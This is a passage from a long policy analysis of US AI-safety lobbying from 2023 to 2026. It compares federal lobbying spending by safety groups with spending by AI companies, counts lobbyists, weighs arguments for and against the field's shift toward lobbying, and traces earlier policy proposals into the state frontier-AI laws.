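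The midterms made that worst outcome less likely, at least for the next two years. But Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and the Republicans negotiating there have wanted preemption. If those Republicans offer strong federal safety rules in exchange for it, AI safety groups may have to choose between getting those rules and keeping their allies.

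## Lobbying spending by safety groups and industry, 2023–2026

According to federal filings, seven companies with large stakes in AI spent roughly 21 to 31 times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as five AI safety groups did. OpenAI alone spent nearly the same amount as the five groups combined.

### What the safety groups reported

The table covers the groups that began lobbying early or led the later campaigns. Some 2025 totals are ranges because a group's own reports may already include what it paid outside firms. The lower figure is the total from the group's own reports, and the higher one adds those fees. A dash marks a year with no reliable total.

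| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Close to $100,000 (October–December) | About $300,000–$380,000 | $152,000 (January–June) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Close to $100,000 (October–December) | — | $310,000–$420,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not registered | About $0.8–$1.2 million (April–December) | About $1.0–$1.6 million |
| AI Policy Network | Not yet lobbying | — | $264,000–$349,000 (January–September) |
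| Encode | No lobbyist of its own | No lobbyist of its own | $50,000 (April–June) |
| Future of Life Institute | — | — | — |

The 2023 figures come from Politico. Its figure for the Action Fund is plausible, since Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists the fund's total spending that year as $139,139.

Legis1, a service that summarizes federal filings, reports that the Center for AI Policy spent $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second, when it was running out of money. The center's 2024 spending is less certain because Legis1's two running totals differ. One is $483,720 from late 2023 to March 2025, which leaves about $306,000 for 2024, and the other is $531,720 from 2024 to June 2025, which leaves about $380,000.

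Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accounts for about half of the groups' spending in 2025. Legis1 puts ARI's total at $2.81 million since April 2024 and lists $980,000 in fees to three outside firms. If the total counts those fees twice, ARI spent $1.83 million. Over the seven quarters to the end of 2025, that averages $261,000 a quarter, compared with $401,000 for the larger total. U.S. Senate records show that ARI reported $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024. This is closer to the lower average, but ARI's spending may have grown after that quarter.

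The safety groups' total is too low because it leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which has lobbied through outside firms since before 2023. It also leaves out newer groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI Action, whose *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists three lobbyists who worked on the defense bill and several chip bills in late 2025.

Open Philanthropy, which had mostly stayed away from lobbying before 2023, now has an affiliated fund with lobbyists. Legis1 found two reports for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund in the second quarter of 2026. Each listed $110,000 and involved the same firm, Kyle House Group, so they may describe the same money. Neither report listed an issue, and Open Philanthropy also funds work on subjects such as global health, so the lobbying may have had nothing to do with AI.

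### The $420,000 figure for the Action Fund

Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the fund's 2025 lobbying spending at $420,000, combining $310,000 that the fund reported itself with $110,000 that it paid the firm Michael Best. The entry describes the total as verified from Senate records, but the wiki's automated check in April 2026 rated it "unverifiable" because the link led to a search form rather than the filings.

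The fund probably spent $310,000 altogether, because its own total should already include the $110,000 it paid Michael Best. The other $200,000 would have gone to its own staff and other costs. Adding the fee to the fund's total gives $420,000, which would be right only if the fund had mistakenly left the fee out of its reports. The filings do not rule that out.

The evidence of double counting is stronger for the AI Policy Network. Legis1 put the network's spending for the first nine months of 2025 at $349,000 by adding $85,000 in fees to Skyline Capitol to the $264,000 the network reported. But the network's own *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers January to March 2026, lists among its lobbyists Chris Stewart, whose firm is Skyline Capitol, and Clay White, whom U.S. Senate records give as Skyline's contact. If the network names the firm's people in its own reports, it very likely includes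 the firm's fees too. Its spending for the first nine months of 2025 would then be $264,000.

Encode also used an outside firm. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 over three filings and names the firm as TheGroup DC. Encode's own report for the second quarter of 2025 lists $50,000 (U.S. Senate, 2025). Adding the two figures would risk the same error.

A reader can also undercount a company's spending by mistaking one outside firm's report for the total. Legis1 states in its article on the AI Policy Network that Anthropic spent $90,000 in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic had reported $910,000 the quarter before, so the $90,000 was probably one outside firm's fee.

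### What the companies reported

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.1 million (January–September) | $1.2 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.44 million (January–June) | — |
| Anthropic | $1.27 million (January–June) | $1.97 million |

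*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the full-year totals and reports that Meta spent more on lobbying than any other company in any industry. The figures for Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz come from Axios (2025), and the figure for OpenAI comes from PowerMap (2026). The 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

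Lobbying has grown fastest at the newer companies. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, when it hired its first in-house lobbyist, and $1.76 million in 2024. Over the same period its team of outside lobbyists grew from three to 15, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, and came to include former senator Norm Coleman. Nvidia spent seven times as much in 2025 as in 2024, so its 2024 spending must have been about $700,000. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reported. They already had large lobbying operations before ChatGPT.

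Some of this growth has little to do with AI, since federal lobbying on all subjects rose 15.9 percent in 2025, by LegiList's count. But the increases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were far larger.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter. This was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

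POGO's total is hard to reconcile with the table. If $7.5 million was a 23 percent increase, the three companies must have spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their figures in the table add up to only $4.42 million. The most likely explanation is that POGO added outside firms' fees to totals that already included them, as Longterm Wiki seems to have done for the Action Fund. A 23 percent increase on $4.42 million would give about $5.4 million for the third quarter. POGO's growth rate is therefore more reliable than its total, if POGO counted both quarters the same way.

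### Three ways to calculate the ratio

The best year for a comparison is 2025, the last full year and the first in which all five groups with known figures lobbied. Several of the totals are incomplete, so the calculation needs some assumptions:

- OpenAI spent at its nine-month average for the rest of the year, which gives $2.8 million.
- Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz kept spending at their April–June rates, which gives $3.1 million and $3.0 million.
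- ARI's spending since April 2024 was even across the seven quarters.
- The AI Policy Network spent as much in the last quarter as in the third, when it reported $124,000.
- Encode spent $50,000 in each of the last three quarters.
- The Center for AI Policy spent nothing on lobbying after June.

The five groups then spent between $2.0 million and $2.9 million. The higher figure adds all the outside firms' fees. These include $130,000 that the AI Policy Network paid Skyline Capitol over four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*.

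| Companies included | Their spending in 2025 | Company dollars per safety-group dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | $62.6 million | 21–31 |
| AI developers only (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $5.9 million | 2.0–2.9 |
| AI developers without Anthropic (OpenAI) | $2.8 million | 1.0–1.4 |

"AI developers" here means companies whose main business is building frontier models. Google, Meta and Microsoft also build them, and adding these companies to OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the ratio to between 19 and 27. The narrower rows exclude all three because much of their lobbying concerns other subjects. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, according to Axios.

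Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the money was for AI. If it was 10 percent at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and all of it at the other four companies, the seven spent $18.7 million on AI, or about six to nine times as much as the safety groups. If it was 50 percent at the first three, the seven spent $38.2 million, or 13 to 19 times as much. Both ratios are large, but at the lower one, a few more donors to the safety groups could make a real difference.

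The assumption that the other four companies lobby only on AI overstates their AI lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz's filing covered digital assets and money-laundering rules. Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress they had worked on copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement. Lobbying to sell software to the Pentagon is not opposition to safety rules, yet every row of the table counts that money against the safety groups.

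The safety groups' lobbying totals also cover only part of their efforts. The Action Fund had expenses of $2.39 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a database of nonprofit finances, and its lobbying in 2025 came to about 13 percent of that amount. Such groups also pay for research, events and public campaigns, most of which the disclosure law does not count. The companies have similar costs and much larger budgets.

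### Which side Anthropic is on

The comparison between safety groups and industry depends heavily on how Anthropic is classified. Adding its $3.1 million to the safety groups' spending brings their 2025 total to between $5.1 million and $6.0 million, about twice what OpenAI spent. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic as part of the industry, while Axios lists its political donation under "the other side," opposite the industry's super PAC.

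Whether Anthropic's lobbying supports the safety groups' goals depends on the bill. In the second quarter of 2025 it lobbied on the AI provisions of the budget bill that contained the moratorium. Its chief executive publicly opposed the moratorium, so its lobbyists presumably wanted the same result as Encode's and ARI's. In 2026 Anthropic reportedly opposed letting the government seek injunctions, which would have helped it enforce the binding standards those groups wanted. Quarterly spending totals would not separate the two kinds of work.

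Opponents of AI regulation have much more money than its supporters, but the filings do not support the claim that they have all of it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," although his own group pays lobbyists to ask for regulation. POGO noted in its article that some companies favor more oversight, and one of the three companies in its total was Anthropic.

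Some of Anthropic's lobbying was probably self-defense. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* recounts the company's dispute with David Sacks of the White House, who accused it of keeping liberal staff to lobby for President Biden's AI policies. Anthropic also had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and any company in that position would want lobbyists in Washington to protect its contracts, whatever it thought about safety laws.

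### How many lobbyists work on AI

Counting lobbyists avoids some problems with comparing spending, because it shows who mentioned AI in their filings. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched five years of lobbying filings for references to AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who lobbied on these subjects at least once | 1,332 | 3,570 |
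| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Pairings of a lobbyist with a client | 1,672 | 6,110 |

The last row counts pairings of lobbyists and clients, so a lobbyist with five clients is counted five times. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 percent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists on AI, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, Google with 45, Andreessen Horowitz with 42 and Nvidia with 28.

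The other 18 percent included lobbyists for unions, universities and other advocacy organizations as well as safety groups. Many of the corporate clients used AI but did not develop it. Netflix, the American Hospital Association and the drug industry's trade group each had about 30 lobbyists on these subjects. A hospital association may want clear rules for medical software and have no opinion about frontier models. The count shows that business has many more lobbyists than public-interest groups, but not how many lobbyists oppose safety laws.

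A count of AI lobbyists treats someone who mentioned AI once in a year the same as someone who worked on nothing else. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted every lobbyist for six large companies in the first quarter of 2026, whatever the subject. It found 307, including 88 at Alphabet and 86 at Meta. Public Citizen's counts of AI lobbyists in 2025 were about half as high for Google and two-thirds as high for Meta. The years differ, but the comparison suggests that AI has become part of the job for many of these companies' lobbyists, though it doesn't show how much of their time AI takes up.

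ARI listed two lobbyists in its report for the third quarter of 2024. The AI Policy Network listed six in early 2026, including those from Skyline Capitol. In January 2026 ARI hired another firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, whose two lobbyists on the account had never lobbied Congress or worked there. Legis1 interpreted the hire as a sign that ARI valued technical knowledge over connections.

Outside firms are also a problem because they can work for clients with different aims. Issue One found that 30 of the 307 lobbyists worked for firms representing at least two of the six companies. The disclosure law does not stop a safety group from hiring a firm that also represents OpenAI. An advocate could reasonably object that the firm would learn the group's plans while earning more from the company those plans were meant to restrain. The group might answer that it was paying for access to a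 particular senator's office, and that few firms with good access have no technology clients. The group's payments to the firm would count as safety spending even if the firm's loyalties were divided.

### What spending can show about influence

The number of lobbyists working on AI rose while Congress passed no binding rules for frontier models, and Public Citizen blames the surge for having "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." Its report shows who was lobbying but does not test whether Congress would have acted with far fewer lobbyists. It might not have, since it had also failed for years to pass comprehensive laws on software and digital platforms.

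Companies may also spend more because they are losing. POGO linked the increase in the third quarter of 2026 to public criticism and the prospect of regulation. A company has little reason to hire more lobbyists unless it fears a new law. Researchers who simply compared spending with results might therefore find that heavy spenders often lost, and wrongly conclude that lobbying does not help.

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said companies were lobbying for government policies that support them as much as they were lobbying against regulation. For example, a company could get government help building data centers but fail to block mandatory safety tests.

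The defeat of the moratorium is the clearest case in which the side with the larger budget lost. That year, the seven companies outspent the five groups by at least 20 to one. Much of the pressure on senators came from people whose efforts don't count toward safety groups' reported spending, such as governors and podcast listeners. The companies were able to press for preemption again within months, so the vote does not prove that money is useless.

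Nvidia's experience also weakens the case that spending more on lobbying brings better results. In July 2025 Axios observed that the company was winning major victories in Washington despite spending less than its peers. That year the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia spent less than a fifth as much on lobbying as Meta in 2025, but officials have a reason to listen to it regardless, because it makes chips that the government and the rest of the industry want.

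Money matters most for the smallest groups, because without it they may not be able to lobby at all. By Legis1's totals, the Center for AI Policy reported about half a million dollars in lobbying and held 406 meetings with congressional offices, or one for roughly every $1,200 to $1,300. A group with no lobbyists would have struggled to arrange those meetings. One more lobbyist probably makes much less difference to Meta, which has 86. Spending 20 times as much therefore does not give a company 20 times the access, though 86 lobbyists can follow many more bills at once and return to the same offices more often.

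A better test would be to compare legislators who met with lobbyists with similar legislators who did not, and see whether the first group was more likely to change positions afterward. The federal filings cannot support such a study because the quarterly reports show whether a group lobbied the House or the Senate, but not which members or staff it met.

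## Whether lobbying reversed the earlier strategy or built on it

Before 2023, the funders most worried about AI mostly avoided lobbying, partly because they feared that a well-meant law could do harm. By 2026 AI safety groups were lobbying in Washington and the states and spending millions on elections. People in the field interpret this change in four ways:

- Lobbying discarded a sound caution, because pressing for laws too early can provoke opposition and tie AI safety to one party. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, comes closest to this view.
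- Lobbying was the planned use of expertise once legislators were ready to act. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy advised people in 2021 to build credibility and use it later, and the funder still describes its policy work in similar terms.
- The earlier caution was a mistake that cost years. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed in 2025, argues this at length, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie makes a milder case in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.
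- There was no real shift, because most money and staff still go to research and training. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an appeal to donors, makes this complaint.

Green-Lowe also agrees with much of the last view, since he thinks funders are still making the same mistake.

### Leicht's case against the 2023 approach

Leicht published his article in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. He argued that safety advocates had succeeded in 2023 by reaching politicians first. Few politicians understood AI then, and most knew they didn't, so they welcomed experts who could explain it. The experts could add warnings to their explanations. Leicht's main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, who met repeatedly with safety advocates, set up a government AI safety institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

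By 2025 politicians believed, rightly or not, that they understood AI. An aide could also find out with one search which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A Republican who heard a national security argument for safety tests might recognize the tests as a policy that Democrats had wanted the year before.

Leicht considered three ways to make politicians act and concluded that safety groups could use none of them. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules but cared more about other issues. Neither party had adopted AI safety as a cause, but Republicans associated it with President Biden, so the groups had a partisan reputation without a party's help. Congress passes many modest bills quietly, with votes from both parties, but only if neither party has to give up much. Republicans would have to give up a good deal to support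 limits on frontier AI, because such limits conflicted with deregulation and the race with China.

He warned the groups against renaming AI safety "AI security" while keeping the same demands, which he thought officials would see through. He also warned against easy victories that would damage the groups' reputation later, such as state AI laws or alliances with people who opposed AI for other reasons. He specifically advised against another fight like the one over SB 1047.

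Leicht's account of the mood in early 2025 was accurate. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recalls that the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had by then become the "AI Action Summit," where Vice President JD Vance said he was "not here to talk about AI safety." She also mentions changes of government and competition over AI as possible causes of this mood, so the advocates' conduct may have mattered less than Leicht thought.

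His advice has held up less well. Seven months after the article, California adopted SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. An alliance much like the ones he warned against helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws that summer. Groups that followed his advice strictly would have stayed out of both fights.

But they were also lucky. Leicht had pointed out that nobody could count on a warning alarming enough to change politicians' minds that also did little damage, and the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were roughly that. And Congress, which he was mainly writing about, has still passed no binding rules for frontier models.

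Leicht's article does not defend the earlier strategy either. Private briefings from neutral experts had been one of that strategy's main methods, and he thought they had largely stopped working.

### The criticism of Biden's executive order

The best example of a backlash is Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. In a discussion of one of Green-Lowe's articles, a reader argued that safety advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power. The administration adopted some of them. The reader thought that alone had created lasting Republican opposition to ideas that had been fairly neutral. Trump later repealed the order.

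Green-Lowe agreed that relying on the order had been careless, because an executive order cannot have sponsors from both parties. He also thought the order had done little to improve safety. It required companies to report the results of safety tests, but a company could report that a model looked dangerous and release it anyway. Stronger protection would have required an act of Congress, which the order made harder to get.

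The reader answered that few people expected Congress to act soon, so an order appealed to anyone who thought time was short. Having to report bad results would also give companies a reason to avoid them. Another participant doubted that the Republican opposition would last, noting that congressional Republicans had just proposed protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

This episode weakens the view that lobbying caused the backlash. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had registered to lobby only seven weeks before Biden signed the order, and the Center for AI Policy registered three weeks afterward. RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, had helped draft the order. If the order made AI safety look like a Democratic cause, the expert advice that funders considered safer than lobbying was at least partly responsible.

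### Expertise saved for the right moment

On the view that lobbying built on the earlier strategy, the early funders were waiting until legislators wanted advice and it was clearer which policies were good. Both happened to some extent in 2023. ChatGPT made Congress curious about AI, and Muehlhauser published twelve policies that he tentatively thought would help. Experts trained in the meantime could then explain, draft and criticize bills.

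The moratorium fight supports this account, because lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI analyzed the compromise text within hours and lobbying groups took their analysis to senators. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still emphasizes preparation. In its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney says philanthropy should provide "well-vetted ideas on the shelf and thoughtful people in the room." His job combines grants for US AI policy with government relations.

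But a plan to use expertise "when the time is right" is consistent with lobbying that began at almost any date. Showing that the lobbying was planned would require evidence that the funders had said beforehand what would make them begin, and Muehlhauser named no such condition in his published advice. Four volunteers with no political experience founded the Center for AI Policy, and Open Philanthropy later declined to fund it. That looks more like impatient people acting on their own than the next stage of a plan. Open Philanthropy did support Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), so it may have accepted lobbying in principle but preferred a different group.

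### Green-Lowe's answers to three reasons for waiting

In a series of articles in 2025, Green-Lowe replied to people who wanted more research before the field did much lobbying.

Green-Lowe thought "nobody knows which policies would help" had been a fair objection when the field was new but no longer was. The policies he favored would all make a company consult someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars. He was confident that a second opinion would improve executives' decisions, because they keep most of the profit from an early release but bear little of the harm if it goes wrong.

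He also compared the costs and benefits of a strict law. He estimated that it would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. If the law has a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, its expected benefit is $1 trillion.

On these figures, a reduction in risk of about one in a million would justify a year's compliance costs. Those costs therefore hardly matter compared with whether the law lowers or raises the risk. A law might, for example, have a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it.

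| If the law backfires, it raises the risk by | Expected change in risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.02 points lower | $200 billion gain |
| 0.15 points | None | Zero |
| 0.2 points | 0.02 points higher | $200 billion loss |

This is Muehlhauser's old problem of sign uncertainty, and a large estimate of the benefit does not remove it. Green-Lowe had to show that his policies were unlikely to backfire. He argued that AI companies already pay very high costs to stay in places like San Francisco, so an audit rule would not drive them abroad. He also argued that a $1 million audit would not create a monopoly among companies that spend $1 billion on a model. A reader replied that the companies could stay and still lose customers, because American cloud providers might offer a Chinese model instead if training a model in the United States became much harder.

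Green-Lowe also addressed the objection that the field does not yet know how to lobby. He argued that people learn politics by doing it, much as doctors learn to treat children by doing more than writing for medical journals. He thought ordinary courtesy would prevent most disasters, and that about four hours of training could teach a well-meaning advocate to avoid partisan language.

Delay would not prevent opposition either. He counted 299 federal lobbyists at four technology companies in 2024: 126 at Amazon, 90 at Alphabet, 65 at Meta and 18 at OpenAI. At least one of them would notice a serious AI bill during the months it takes to pass. A reader with lobbying experience objected that most of these lobbyists spend their time on other subjects, and that several from one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024. Both points weaken the idea that the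 companies and the safety groups have separate, opposing lobbies, but neither makes a bill easier to hide.

SB 1047 is some evidence for learning by practice. Its author failed to get it enacted, learned which provisions drew the most opposition, and passed a narrower law a year later. But practice can also damage a field's reputation. Segerie recalls that when a 2022 article urged more people to work on buying time instead of technical research, the community concluded that outreach backfires when done badly and that it would be done badly. He now wants far more outreach, but he considers that conclusion "probably reasonable on the evidence of the time."

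The field has too few senior politicians, and Green-Lowe proposed hiring more. He recommended grants that last several years, because experienced people with families and mortgages will not join a group that may close in six months. Hiring ten people by himself had taken him a year, so he also suggested paying recruiters, who charge about 20 percent of a new employee's salary.

The shortage may partly reflect a lack of jobs. A reader of *Stop donating to AI safety research* with five or six years of experience in advocacy and lobbying in Britain wanted to work on AI safety, but had seen only one or two suitable openings in the previous six to twelve months. In the United States, two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, now lead the safety groups' largest political network, which suggests that these groups could recruit senior people once they had the money.

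In his final argument, Green-Lowe estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support could produce working regulations by October 2027. If advocates first needed three years to build that support, the date would be about 2030. Waiting therefore looks risky to anyone who expects dangerous AI before then. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, Tristan Williams likewise accepts that advocacy can backfire but thinks urgency eventually makes the risk worth taking.

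It is harder to show that the groups lost years by not lobbying before 2023. Congress might have ignored a frontier AI bill in 2020, when few members had seen a capable chatbot. Even after ChatGPT, the opportunity was limited. By December 2024, Leicht thought it had been too small for what the groups that tried to use it wanted to achieve (*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, 2024). Earlier lobbying might have given those groups better contacts and bills they had already tested when the opportunity came, but nobody can say whether a law would have passed.

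### Eleven policies that nobody had finished

Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies. Researchers or officials had proposed them, often years earlier, but to his knowledge nobody had worked out the details and taken the policies to the people who could adopt them.

| Policy | What already existed in 2025 | What Green-Lowe thought was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI companies' windfall profits | A 2020 GovAI proposal with rates for different levels of profit | A clause for company charters |
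| Antitrust waiver for safety talks between companies | A 2021 proposal | A letter for the Justice Department to sign |
| Strict liability (paying for harm even without negligence) | Legal studies from 2019 and 2024 | Bills for all 50 states |
| Visas for AI researchers | A general idea | Who would qualify, and under what program |
| Compulsory insurance | A paper on its benefits | Minimum coverage, deductibles and exclusions |
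| Federal grants for safety research | $20 million in 2023 | A proposal for more |
| International crisis hotline | A 2024 proposal | Staffing, powers, and a plan if China did not answer |
| Monitoring of computing power | A 2023 paper on inspections | Inspectors, penalties and the cost of new chip features |
| Limits on lethal autonomous weapons | Support from at least 30 countries | Treaty text and a justified technical limit |
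| Federal risk standards | A voluntary framework | Companies' promises to follow it, and a way to score them |
| Researchers' access to AI models | Some companies' own programs | Rules on who gets access and how much |

He thought writing a real bill taught people things that a research paper would not. When the Center for AI Policy drafted its model law, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new safety office. The center asked NIST, the federal standards agency, learned that it had no interest in enforcing rules, and decided that the Commerce Department would need a new office.

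One reader replied that a field should produce many more ideas than bills, because some ideas turn out to be useless or harmful. The reader, who admitted to judging quickly and without expertise, considered only three of the eleven clearly good and worth pursuing soon: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and the monitoring of computing power. The reader thought visas might make it easier for foreign spies to get in, and insurance might make companies take more risks. Green-Lowe did not mind having five or ten times as many ideas as bills, but he objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on ideas as on drafting.

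The table supports Green-Lowe on that point, but it also shows that much of the missing work was research, such as calculating how much insurance a developer needs or what it would cost to put location tracking in chips. A funder could accept his whole list and respond by hiring different researchers instead of lobbyists.

### Where the money still goes

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has expanded its funding for research and training far faster than the safety groups have expanded their lobbying. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One $160 million grant, to a new AI alignment research organization, was at least 55 times what five leading safety groups together spent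 on federal lobbying in 2025.

That comparison shows only scale, because much of the lobbying money came from other donors. *Stop donating to AI safety research* found three policy grants among 158 that the funder made for work on advanced AI in 2025. A reader named five more large ones. With those included, policy would still make up only about 5 percent of the grants.

Green-Lowe's staff count also showed more people in research. These figures show that research kept most of the money and people, but they are weaker evidence that nothing changed, because lobbying costs much less than research that needs a lot of computing power. The field went from almost no registered lobbyists to several lobbying groups and a network of super PACs, which is a new kind of work even if it takes a small share of the budget. Election spending has also increased that share. By October, safety groups and individual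 donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, equal to almost 5 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit.

### Whether fellows and researchers became lobbyists

Some people from the earlier research and training programs went on to work in lobbying groups, including Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy and Nick Beckstead of the Secure AI Project. This is what we would expect if lobbying was the planned use of expertise.

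Most of the other prominent figures learned politics in Congress or at the Pentagon. The Horizon Institute's first fellows started only in 2022, so few of them could have been senior by 2026. The groups mostly gained political skill by recruiting people who already had it. Researchers contributed more by providing information, such as the legal analysis of the moratorium, than by serving as staff.

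Nobody has published a list of where former fellows went that would show whether lobbying reversed the earlier strategy or built on it. Horizon's figure for alumni in policy and government jobs could include both safety groups' lobbyists and the congressional aides they lobby. A useful study would test whether offices that hosted fellows later supported more AI safety bills than similar offices that hosted none.

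### Whether support split by party

A party gap in support for AI regulation existed before most of the lobbying began. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of government regulation of AI in general and of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Safety lobbyists can hardly have created that gap, though they might have widened it.

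Among the public, majorities in both parties want more AI regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more. Overall support had risen six points since December 2025. Republicans were closer to Democrats than independents were, which doesn't fit a simple party split. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency.

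Poll answers change when a question mentions foreign competition. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), 86 percent favored mandatory independent safety standards, even if they slowed AI down. But in a Politico poll described in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), respondents were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. In the same poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so many people who took the danger seriously were still unwilling to risk falling behind.

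Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In mid-September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll found a small Republican advantage on handling AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage.

Elected officials were more divided than voters. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with binding laws on frontier AI, all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they adopted them. Republicans are also a minority in the House's AI safety caucus. Yet many Republican governors and state legislators opposed the moratorium. Republican politicians seem to have been more willing to defend a state's right to regulate AI than to pass strict rules themselves.

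AI might have become a partisan issue without any safety lobbying. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, describes AI's effects on work as a new subject of party conflict, and safety groups were far less active in most of those countries than in the United States. The evidence lacks a survey that asked Americans the same question about frontier AI before and after 2023 and reported the answers by party. Even such a survey would not separate the effects of the lobbying from those of Biden's order, the industry's campaign and Trump's election, all of which came within about a year.

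### Whether the new laws used earlier ideas

Several provisions in the new state laws resemble proposals that researchers and funders had published earlier. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) made a case for regulating the most capable models. Markus Anderljung worked at GovAI, one of the groups that funders had supported to build expertise. Six months later, in a Lawfare article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) summarized the needs as strong oversight, transparent reporting and effective risk management. The table compares more specific proposals with the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

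| Provision | Earlier proposal | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of safety incidents | Muehlhauser's 2023 list | California and New York |
| Independent checks | Muehlhauser's 2023 list; SB 1047 | Illinois, as annual audits from 2028 |
| Published safety plans | SB 1047; Anthropic's 2024 letter | California and New York |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047 | California |
| Licenses for frontier models | Muehlhauser's 2023 list; the 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute and Encode | None |

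Other states have taken up independent checks, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that lets the state choose up to five expert organizations to assess AI systems against its risk standards. Virginia told a state commission to study whether such organizations would be practical and useful.

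The laws match Muehlhauser's list most closely on modest measures. Legislators adopted reporting and audits but not licensing, the most ambitious item on the list. SB 53's central requirement, published safety plans, was not on his list. Companies such as Anthropic had already written voluntary plans, so legislators could make an existing practice mandatory.

A similar idea in an earlier paper does not prove that the paper influenced the law. Many industries have to report accidents and undergo audits, and a legislator could have borrowed either rule from aviation or banking. Early drafts, or interviews with the people who wrote the bills, would be better evidence of where each provision came from. For SB 53, the public record goes back to the recommendations of Newsom's expert group and to the failed SB 1047, which a lobbying group had helped sponsor. Research may have supplied some of the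 ideas, but the final provisions also depended on which ones survived a political fight.
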